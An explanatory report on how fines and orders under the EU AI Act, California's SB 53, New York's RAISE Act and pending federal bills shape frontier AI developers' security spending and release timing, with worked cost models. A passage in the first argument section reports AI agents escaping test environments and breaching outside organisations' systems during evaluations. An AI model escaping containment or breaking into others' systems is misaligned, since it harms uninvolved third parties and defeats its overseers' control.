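# How regulatory penalties change frontier AI developers' security spending and release timing

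## The penalties that frontier developers face, and what they could change

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For years these companies decided largely for themselves how well to guard their models, how long to test them and when to release them. The European Union passed a law in 2024 that imposes safety and security duties on them, and several American states have done the same since 2025. Developers that breach these duties can be fined. Do the fines make developers spend more on security and testing? Do they delay releases or hasten them? Does the cost of complying favour large companies over small ones?

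A regulatory penalty is a sanction a public authority or court can impose for breaking a rule. It is usually a fine, but it can also be an order to correct, restrict or withdraw a product. Such an order may well hurt a company more than a fine if its income depends on its newest model. A compliance duty is something the law requires, such as testing a model, protecting it from theft, publishing a document or reporting an incident.

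Security spending covers the money, staff and computing power that a developer uses to prevent theft or misuse of its models and to keep models under test inside their test environment. A thief would most want the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Testing means evaluating a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, whether the developer or outsiders do it.

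In the textbook account, a fine affects security spending through the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that an authority imposes it. For example, if a developer had a one-in-ten chance of receiving a $1 million fine, the expected penalty would be $100,000. A security measure that cost $80,000 and removed the risk entirely would be worth buying for that reason alone. One that cost $5 million would not, though the developer might have other reasons to buy it. The expected penalty therefore depends on both the maximum fine in the statute and the likelihood that a violation is discovered and proven in court. That likelihood depends a good deal on what the law treats as a violation.

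Release timing is when a developer makes a model available, to whom and in which countries. A law can delay releases or bring them forward. Tests and reports required before a release take time. An exemption for earlier releases, which spares products placed on the market before a set date or gives them longer to comply, gives developers a reason to release sooner. Developers may also already be in an early-release race, in which each firm releases sooner than it would alone because the first to release gains customers.

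A fixed compliance cost, the part of the cost of obeying a rule that is the same for companies of any size, takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If the lawyers and reports cost $2 million a year (again an invented figure), they take 4% of revenue at a company that earns $50 million and 0.04% at one that earns $5 billion. An incumbent, a company already established in a market when a rule takes effect, can often bear such a cost more easily than a newcomer.

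### The laws and their ceilings

The European rules are part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build on. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that this power covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

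California was the first American state to enact a frontier AI law. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Governor Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to the Californian text. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds most of the two laws' definitions identical.

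| Law | Who can be fined | What it punishes | Largest fine | Who enforces it | Fines possible since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; the security duties fall only on models with "systemic risk" | Breach of the Act's duties, refusal of information or access, disobeying an order | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
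| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers whose models someone develops, deploys or operates in New York | Much the same as California, plus failure to register | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for registration failures | State Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for registration | 1 January 2027 |

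Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. They classify a frontier developer as large when it and its affiliates take in more than $500 million in gross revenue. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and has no revenue test.

The ceilings are also calculated differently. The European ceiling is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. The American ceilings apply to each violation and don't vary with the company's earnings. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the amount depends on how severe the violation is, and only the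 Attorney General may sue. The section doesn't treat each day of a continuing breach as a new violation, so a court would have to decide how many violations a developer commits by ignoring its framework for six months.

Illinois has joined these two states with SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), written for a federal bill that would displace such laws, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related frontier safety statutes.

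### Three kinds of breach

A developer can fail to disclose something, fail to follow its own safety framework (the published document that sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models), or fall short of a level of security that the law requires. These failures require different evidence to prove, and they give a company different reasons to spend.

All three laws in the table punish **failure to disclose**. In California and New York, a large developer must publish its framework and, before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a transparency report. The report gives the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. It also summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least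 $1 billion in property damage. In California, the developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the risks from its own internal use of its models.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

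According to Gluck, the definition of an incident includes unauthorised access to a model's weights when it results in death or bodily injury. On that wording, a developer does not have to report a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone. This is presumably the most common kind of theft, and the fine for failing to report does not apply to it.

California's law requires every frontier developer, including those below $500 million in revenue, to publish a transparency report, but its penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that omits the report breaks the law without facing a fine under that section.

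The two American laws come closest to regulating conduct by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. A framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses third parties to assess risk, reviews safeguards before deciding to deploy, and secures unreleased weights. The California Legislature lists failure to comply with one's own framework as a separate ground for a fine.

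Each developer is therefore held to a framework that it wrote itself. A company that promises an outside test before every release commits a violation if it skips one, but probably does not if it promised only to "consider" outside testing. Gluck points out that neither law requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing is enough. A developer may also change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

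The EU's AI Act does not specifically make it an offence for a developer to break its own framework, but doing so can still affect the size of a fine. The Act provides for a voluntary code of practice, and developers that sign the code's safety chapter commit to writing and applying a framework. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take such commitments into account when it sets a fine.

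Only the EU penalizes developers for falling short of a required level of security. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), to assess and reduce the systemic risks, and to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider that does less breaks the law, regardless of what its own documents promised.

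However, "adequate" protection has no numerical threshold. The code of practice fills in some of the detail, but in a contested case the Commission would still have to show what protection would have been adequate for the model in question at the time. It would also have to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, because Article 101 allows fines only in those cases.

Suppose a developer keeps the weights of an unreleased model on a poorly guarded server and somebody copies them. If the model falls under the European rules, the Commission can ask whether the protection was adequate. The Attorney General of California has to find a promise of better protection in the developer's framework, or a false statement about the protection. If the framework was vague and the company kept quiet, there may be nothing to sue over. The European law therefore gives the developer a reason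 to improve its security, while the Californian law gives it a reason to make its practice match its promises, which it can do by improving its security or by promising less.

### What the Commission can do besides fining

The Commission's other powers matter at least as much for release timing. They build on one another.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the technical documentation that the Act requires and for any further information it needs to judge compliance. Stan notes that refusing such a request is finable on its own, and under Article 101 so is giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. This power makes violations easier to detect because the Commission does not have to wait for a leak or a whistleblower. The Commission used it early, and *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the first requests to 1 September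 2026.

If documents do not settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. Stan describes the power as covering models before release.

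Under Article 93 the Commission can also order a provider to comply, or to reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can order the provider to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Before issuing an order, the Commission may open a dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that ignores an order can be fined up to the same ceiling of 3% or €15 million.

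None of these steps requires a developer to get approval from the Commission, California or New York before it releases a model. New York comes closest to requiring approval, because a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file with the Department of Financial Services. The filing involves only names, addresses, owners and a fee, which a company can settle in advance. The transparency report matters more for release timing because it has to be ready on the day of release.

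Under Article 111 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of later models had no such grace period, though the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026.

### Washington in December 2026

No federal statute yet sets penalties of this kind for frontier developers. Two bills would.

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the more detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but classifies companies by spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer has taken in more than $50 million over 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development; for a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore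 fall below California's revenue threshold but still be covered by the federal bill.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of its rules on frameworks, audits, transparency reports or incidents. Each day a violation continues would count as a new violation, so a single breach lasting 30 days could lead to $30 million in fines. The fine for failing to register would be $10,000 a day. The bill also defines any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it.

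The bill goes further than state laws on required levels of security. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed outside assessor that judges whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards sufficient for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The penalty clause for this part covers failure to hire the assessor, give it access, answer its findings or publish its reports, but sets no fine for a poor verdict as such.

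If the assessor concludes that a shortfall poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, the largest daily figure in any of these texts. Wilful defiance would also be a crime.

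Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. According to Mills, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. That daily amount is a quarter of the FRONTIER Act's, but the fine could apply to breaches of the board's standards rather than of promises the company wrote itself. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

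Neither bill looks close to passage in its present form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in September. In November the Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the current session ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

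Rep. Lori Trahan is rewriting mainly section 9 of the bill, which would determine whether the state penalties survive. As introduced, the section would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Her office said the clause was aimed at the existing California, New York and Illinois statutes, although the word "new" might seem to exempt them. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, contained a three-year override, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

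The new version would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the federal law and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which describes the outline that Trahan released on 19 November. The full text had not appeared by the end of that month. It will have to specify who decides which law is more protective, because the answer is not obvious. New York's maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, compared with $1 million under the FRONTIER Act, but the federal penalty would accumulate daily.

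A federal override of state law would not necessarily reduce the penalties developers face. If the July text had become law, it would have replaced California's fine of $1 million per violation with a federal fine of $1 million per violation per day, and state Attorneys General who opted in could have sued for it.

The administration has tried to displace state AI rules without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that state laws are preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. None of these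 is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to set state law aside. Under the order, the federal government can sue states and withhold money, which may well make a state hesitate, but the order does not repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation.

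The White House's agreement with developers carries no penalties. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. A signatory that dismisses its auditor breaks its commitment, but no authority can fine it under the accord. If the company had made the same commitment in the framework it publishes in California, breaking it would be a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million.

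## The case that penalties make developers invest in security and testing

Developers decide how well to guard their models, but other people bear much of the damage when safeguards fail. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that had no part in the test. On 30 July, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Those organisations had no say in how Anthropic ran the evaluations.

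A thief who copied the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen might do great harm, nearly all of it to people who had never dealt with the developer. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. Supporters of penalties want to make the company bear part of the outsiders' losses too.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that competition already gives developers a reason to fix failures that customers notice, such as chatbots inventing facts, because fixing them increases sales. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward. Trout cites press reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities or running them only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority.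 The survey measures experts' opinions rather than developers' spending. Trout also works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours compulsory insurance as the remedy.

Supporters of penalties in Brussels wanted the Commission to act before a disaster. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen before the fining power began on 2 August. The letter urged the Commission to use the power "with confidence and resolve", and argued that the credibility of the whole regime depended on the Commission imposing penalties where appropriate. CERNAI, a centre at the University of Pavia, lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several Members of the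 European Parliament among the signatories of what appears to be the same letter.

SaferAI, a non-profit, was one of the organisations behind the letter. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She thought the office could start with cyber risks but should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because nothing had visibly gone wrong there yet. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, similarly argued in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* that companies should prevent harm instead of correcting their mistakes afterwards.

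Regulators have an economic reason to act early. Developers have almost no past cases from which to judge how likely a fine is, so the first decisions will shape what all of them expect.

### The arithmetic of a fine

In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker modeled rule-breaking as a choice in which the offender weighs the gain against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. Applied to security, his model implies that a company will spend until the last dollar reduces its expected losses, including penalties, by one dollar.

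The level of care that is best for society follows the same rule, except that everyone's losses count. Trout describes it as the point where the cost of further precaution equals its benefit to society. A developer reaches that point by itself if its expected penalty for a breach equals the harm the breach does to others. If only one breach in ten leads to a fine, the fine has to be ten times the harm.

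To get from the rule to an amount, one needs to know how fast spending lowers risk. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a formula for this in a 2002 paper on information security. The probability of a breach at spending z is

v/(αz + 1)^β

Here v is the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing, while α and β describe how effective the spending is. If a breach costs the company L, its total expected cost is z + vL/(αz + 1)^β. The cheapest level of spending is

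z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

or zero if αβvL is 1 or less. In that case even the first dollar of security costs more than it saves.

In an invented example, v is 0.4, α and β are both 1, and amounts are in millions of dollars. A developer then minimizes its total expected cost by spending √(0.4L) − 1. If it would lose $100 million from a breach, it spends about $5.3 million, which lowers the chance of a breach from 40% to about 6.3%.

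If the developer is also fined $1 million after every breach, the Californian ceiling for a single violation, its loss from a breach rises from $100 million to $101 million and its spending rises by about $30,000. A fine of $1.2 billion, the European ceiling for a company with a turnover of $40 billion, raises spending to about $21.8 million and lowers the chance of a breach to 1.8%. If a breach would also do $1.2 billion of harm to outsiders, the additional $16.5 million of spending cuts their expected loss from about $76 million to $21 million.

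The return on spending diminishes quickly. The developer's loss has grown thirteenfold, but its spending has only about quadrupled.

Neither law fines a developer automatically after a breach, so the fine is uncertain. A company that cares only about its average cost will add the expected fine to its other losses.

| Chance that a breach leads to a fine of 1,200 | Expected loss from a breach | Security spending | Chance of a breach |
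|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5.3 | 6.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 112 | 5.7 | 6.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 220 | 8.4 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 700 | 15.7 | 2.4% |
| Certain | 1,300 | 21.8 | 1.8% |

The largest European fine has hardly any effect when the chance of incurring it is one in a hundred. Managers will spend more than the table shows if they give a large loss more weight than its expected value, and less if they expect the regulator to back down. They may have reason to expect that. Soares recalls that when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

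The result changes if a developer can avoid the fine altogether by meeting a standard. Suppose the law requires spending of 10, and an inspector has a one-in-ten chance of catching a developer that spends less, whether or not there has been a breach. Without the rule, the developer spends 5.3 and its total expected cost is about 11.6. Spending 10 would bring the total to 13.6, which is about 2 more, so any fine above about 20 makes compliance cheaper. By comparison, a fine of 1,200 that follows one breach in ten leads the developer to spend only 8.4.

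This is probably the best argument for the European approach, which requires adequate security and lets the Commission evaluate a model before anything goes wrong. But it assumes that the developer knows what counts as adequate.

Regulators' orders can add to the losses a developer risks. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. A hypothetical developer that earned $5 billion a year in the EU would lose about $1.2 billion of revenue if it were off the market for three months, roughly as much as the large fine in the example.

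### Required safety in a supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the AI business. Its formula for the cost of accidents is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's, but Tsoy bases it on scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's errors decline as its training data grows.

In Tsoy's set-up, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. An agency suffers if its chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. The agencies then negotiate their access fees, add their own safety training and compete for customers.

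In the basic version, only the agencies pay for accidents. The provider still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but bargaining leaves it with only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would maximize the industry's combined profit. A developer can therefore underspend on safety even when the harm falls on its own customers.

Tsoy then adds regulation. A minimum safety level for the finished chatbots changes nothing if the agencies would have reached it anyway, and raises investment if they would not. A minimum for the provider's own training has a similar effect. The agencies may cut back in response, but never by enough to lower total safety investment. In an earlier analysis by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, by contrast, weak rules can backfire.

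In the main analysis, higher fines for accidents also raise investment. But all of these measures cut profits, and a strict enough minimum can make the agencies give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies would raise both investment and profits, but the public would pay for them.

An appendix on making the provider liable is more directly relevant to fines on developers. Liability for accidents that training can prevent gives the provider a reason to train more. Liability for accidents that no amount of training would prevent works like a tax on every sale, which shrinks the business and so lowers the return on safety. If the regulator only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, investment does not change, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. A penalty therefore increases investment only if it adds to what the industry already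 pays for accidents and developers can avoid it by being safer.

Tsoy's analysis covers ordinary errors, such as toxic answers and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. According to Trout, customers already put pressure on developers over these ordinary errors. The analysis also assumes perfect enforcement. Its results make it plausible that required levels of safety raise investment, but extending that conclusion to stolen weights or an escaped agent would require further evidence.

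### Whether developers can pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets would not cover the damages it might owe. Such a company has too little reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it has. If the developer in the example had only 300 to lose, a loss of 1,300 would affect it no more than a loss of 300, so it would spend about 10 on security instead of 21.8.

Trout examined whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout found it "very implausible" that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. For many of the start-ups, inability to pay was "entirely plausible", because their assets were mostly staff and ideas, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Anthropic might have been able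 to raise the money from investors. Trout could not tell whether OpenAI could, and thought xAI was at less risk than most of being unable to pay because Elon Musk backed it.

There was little sign that the largest technology companies would be unable to pay, but that finding doesn't extend to every frontier developer. The figures also date from mid-2025, when OpenAI projected that its revenue would triple within the year, so they are a poor guide to what it or Anthropic could pay now.

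Regulatory fines are much smaller than $20 billion. Most established companies could pay a European fine of 3% of turnover. The alternative ceiling of €15 million is a heavier burden for a small company. Trout's figures put the annualised revenue of Mistral, the French developer, at only about $30 million, so a fine at that ceiling would have taken more than half its revenue.

The ceilings that keep fines payable also limit how much of the harm a developer pays for. If a disaster cost others $20 billion, a fine of $1.2 billion would equal 6% of that harm.

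Trout does not consider inability to pay the industry's main problem. Trout asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident, and thinks not, because both men believe they are in a race with enormous stakes. This is an appeal to intuition, but it is a problem for supporters of penalties, because if the prospect of losing $20 billion would not change how these companies behave, a fine of $1 billion might not either.

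### Whether anyone would detect a breach

The AI Office has few people for the task. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

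The Next Web adds that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to obtain access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which relays Reuters. In both accounts, the authorities knew because the developers chose to tell them. A developer that kept quiet, or never noticed that someone had copied its weights, would have been harder to catch.

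The Commission has since gained other sources of information. Engineers and contractors can report a developer anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain to the Commission about the model's provider. According to Help Net Security, any individual can use the general complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

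The Commission has also begun to question providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first binding requests to 29 August, three days earlier than Mills does. In one set, the Commission asked providers about the security of their models, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

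Such requests can raise the chance of detection before a breach, as the inspection example requires, if the office has enough experts to judge the answers.

### Whether the money lowers the risk

In the Gordon-Loeb formula, spending always lowers the risk, and α determines how fast. If α were 0.01 instead of 1 in the example, the developer would spend nothing without a fine. With a fine of 1,200 that was certain to be imposed, it would spend 128, but the chance of a breach would still be about 18%, which is a serious risk.

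There is no published value of α for a frontier developer. Tsoy's scaling laws describe how errors decline with more training data, which is a different problem from stopping an attacker who studies the defences and adapts to them. Most measurements of how penalties affect security come from other industries.

The two incidents of July suggest that the answer varies a lot from case to case. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agent reached the internet through a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix yet exists, in another company's software. A developer can't reliably remove unknown flaws in someone else's product by spending more, but it can pay for further barriers and for people to watch what the agent does. Both incidents happened during tests. A penalty that leads a developer to test dangerous capabilities more often gives agents more chances to escape, unless the developer also spends more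 on containment.

Anthropic's case involved a simpler mistake, a misconfiguration that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Checking the connection before the test would probably have prevented the breaches at very little cost, so a penalty would only have had to make someone check.

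## The case that fines become a cost of business or produce paperwork

Critics of these laws doubt that a fine would prompt even an inexpensive check. They argue that the fines are too small to deter companies of this size, which will pay them like any other bill. They also object that if an American state fines a developer for departing from the developer's own safety framework, the easiest way to avoid a fine may be to rewrite the framework.

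### Fines measured against revenue

The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for a single violation, about every 13 minutes. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's yearly rate near $70 billion, which would shorten that time to less than eight minutes. The European maximum of 3% of turnover equals about 11 days of revenue.

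The maximum fine under the EU AI Act rises with a developer's revenue, but with a delay, because Article 101 bases it on turnover in the previous financial year. If revenue has doubled since then, the largest fine equals between five and six days of the developer's current revenue.

A fine that a developer can easily afford may still deter it, depending on what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year skips a required test, releases its model a week early and earns 1% more that week as a result. The gain is about $7.7 million. A single fine of $1 million wouldn't deter that, even if it were certain. A fine of $1.2 billion, 3% of annual revenue, would deter it if the chance of being fined were above about 0.64%.

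The calculation depends heavily on how long the gain lasts. If the customers who came for the early release stay and add 1% to the whole year's revenue, the developer gains $400 million, and the chance of the largest European fine would have to exceed one in three to outweigh that gain. Few regulators catch that large a share of offenders. The example somewhat overstates the incentive to release early, because it counts revenue rather than profit.

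An order to leave the European market can deter the developer too. If it earned $8 billion a year in the EU, a fifth of its revenue, about 55 days out of that market would cost it as much as the largest fine. An order that took all its models off the market for a month would cost it about $670 million, which would deter it from taking the one-week head start if the chance of the order exceeded 1.2%.

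An order against the newest model alone is a weaker threat. If European customers went back to the previous model, the developer would lose only the extra revenue the new one had brought in. The developer would lose much more if they moved to a competitor.

### How California's ceiling fell

California's legislature first proposed much larger fines. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first offence and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

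These penalties applied when a model caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Hess (2025), in *New Laws for AI Developers*, notes that the Attorney General could have sued a developer for failing to take "reasonable care" in a way that threatened public safety. The state would have set that standard of conduct, which is closer to the European approach than to California's current law.

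Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He still called for "severe consequences for bad actors" in his veto message.

In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* describes a draft with fines ranging from $10,000 for minor violations to $10 million for repeated, knowing breaches tied to catastrophic risk. Amendments in early September replaced this range with a single ceiling of $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The committee said the bill's authors had narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, and called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047.

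The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected. They wrote that $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days for companies to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Industry groups and advocates of tougher laws both assume that the law mostly regulates documents.

New York also reduced the maximum fines in its RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written before Governor Hochul signed the act, lists them as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the amounts in the final law.

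The table applies each Californian ceiling, and the European one for comparison, to the early release that gains $7.7 million.

| Rule | Largest fine per violation | Chance of a fine needed to deter the early release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, for a model trained with $1 billion of computing | $100 million, or $300 million for a repeat | 7.7%, or 2.6% for a repeat |
| SB 53 in draft | $10 million | 77% |
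| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 0.64% |

The table overstates the threat of fines under the two abandoned versions. SB 1047 would not have fined a developer for an early release that harmed nobody and posed no imminent risk, and the draft of SB 53 reserved its $10 million penalty for the worst repeat offenders.

### The incentive to promise less

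A law that fines developers for breaking their own frameworks makes every precise promise a legal risk, which encourages developers to write vague ones. That vagueness is a loss, because precise promises seem to affect what companies do. Anthropic (2026) says that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in 2023, led it to build better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' inputs and the model's answers for material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The company built them to meet a standard the policy had set in advance, and put the full set of safeguards into effect in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it describes a specific promise that led to specific spending before any of the fines existed.

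The worry that fines will lead developers to write vaguer frameworks is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the fines are too small. If a $1 million fine can't delay a release by a week, it is also a weak reason to rewrite a company's main safety policy. Developers would have a strong reason to promise less only if a violation had other consequences, such as a public lawsuit, the disclosure of internal emails in court, or the loss of customers who care about security. Violations may well have these consequences, but nobody appears to have measured how large they are.

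### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's policy, the most prominent framework, became less binding soon after SB 53 took effect. In earlier versions, Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this as a pledge to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed the wording in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

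*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the policy's old and new texts. The old policy committed Anthropic to a security standard that would protect model weights from state-level thieves once its models became capable enough. The new one lists that standard among recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place and promised to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. It also added a "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals, on which it will grade itself.

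Anthropic's stated reasons have nothing to do with fines, though a critic of SB 53 might have predicted much of what happened. The company found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. It described the political climate as hostile to regulation. It also thought no single company could meet the strictest requirements, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

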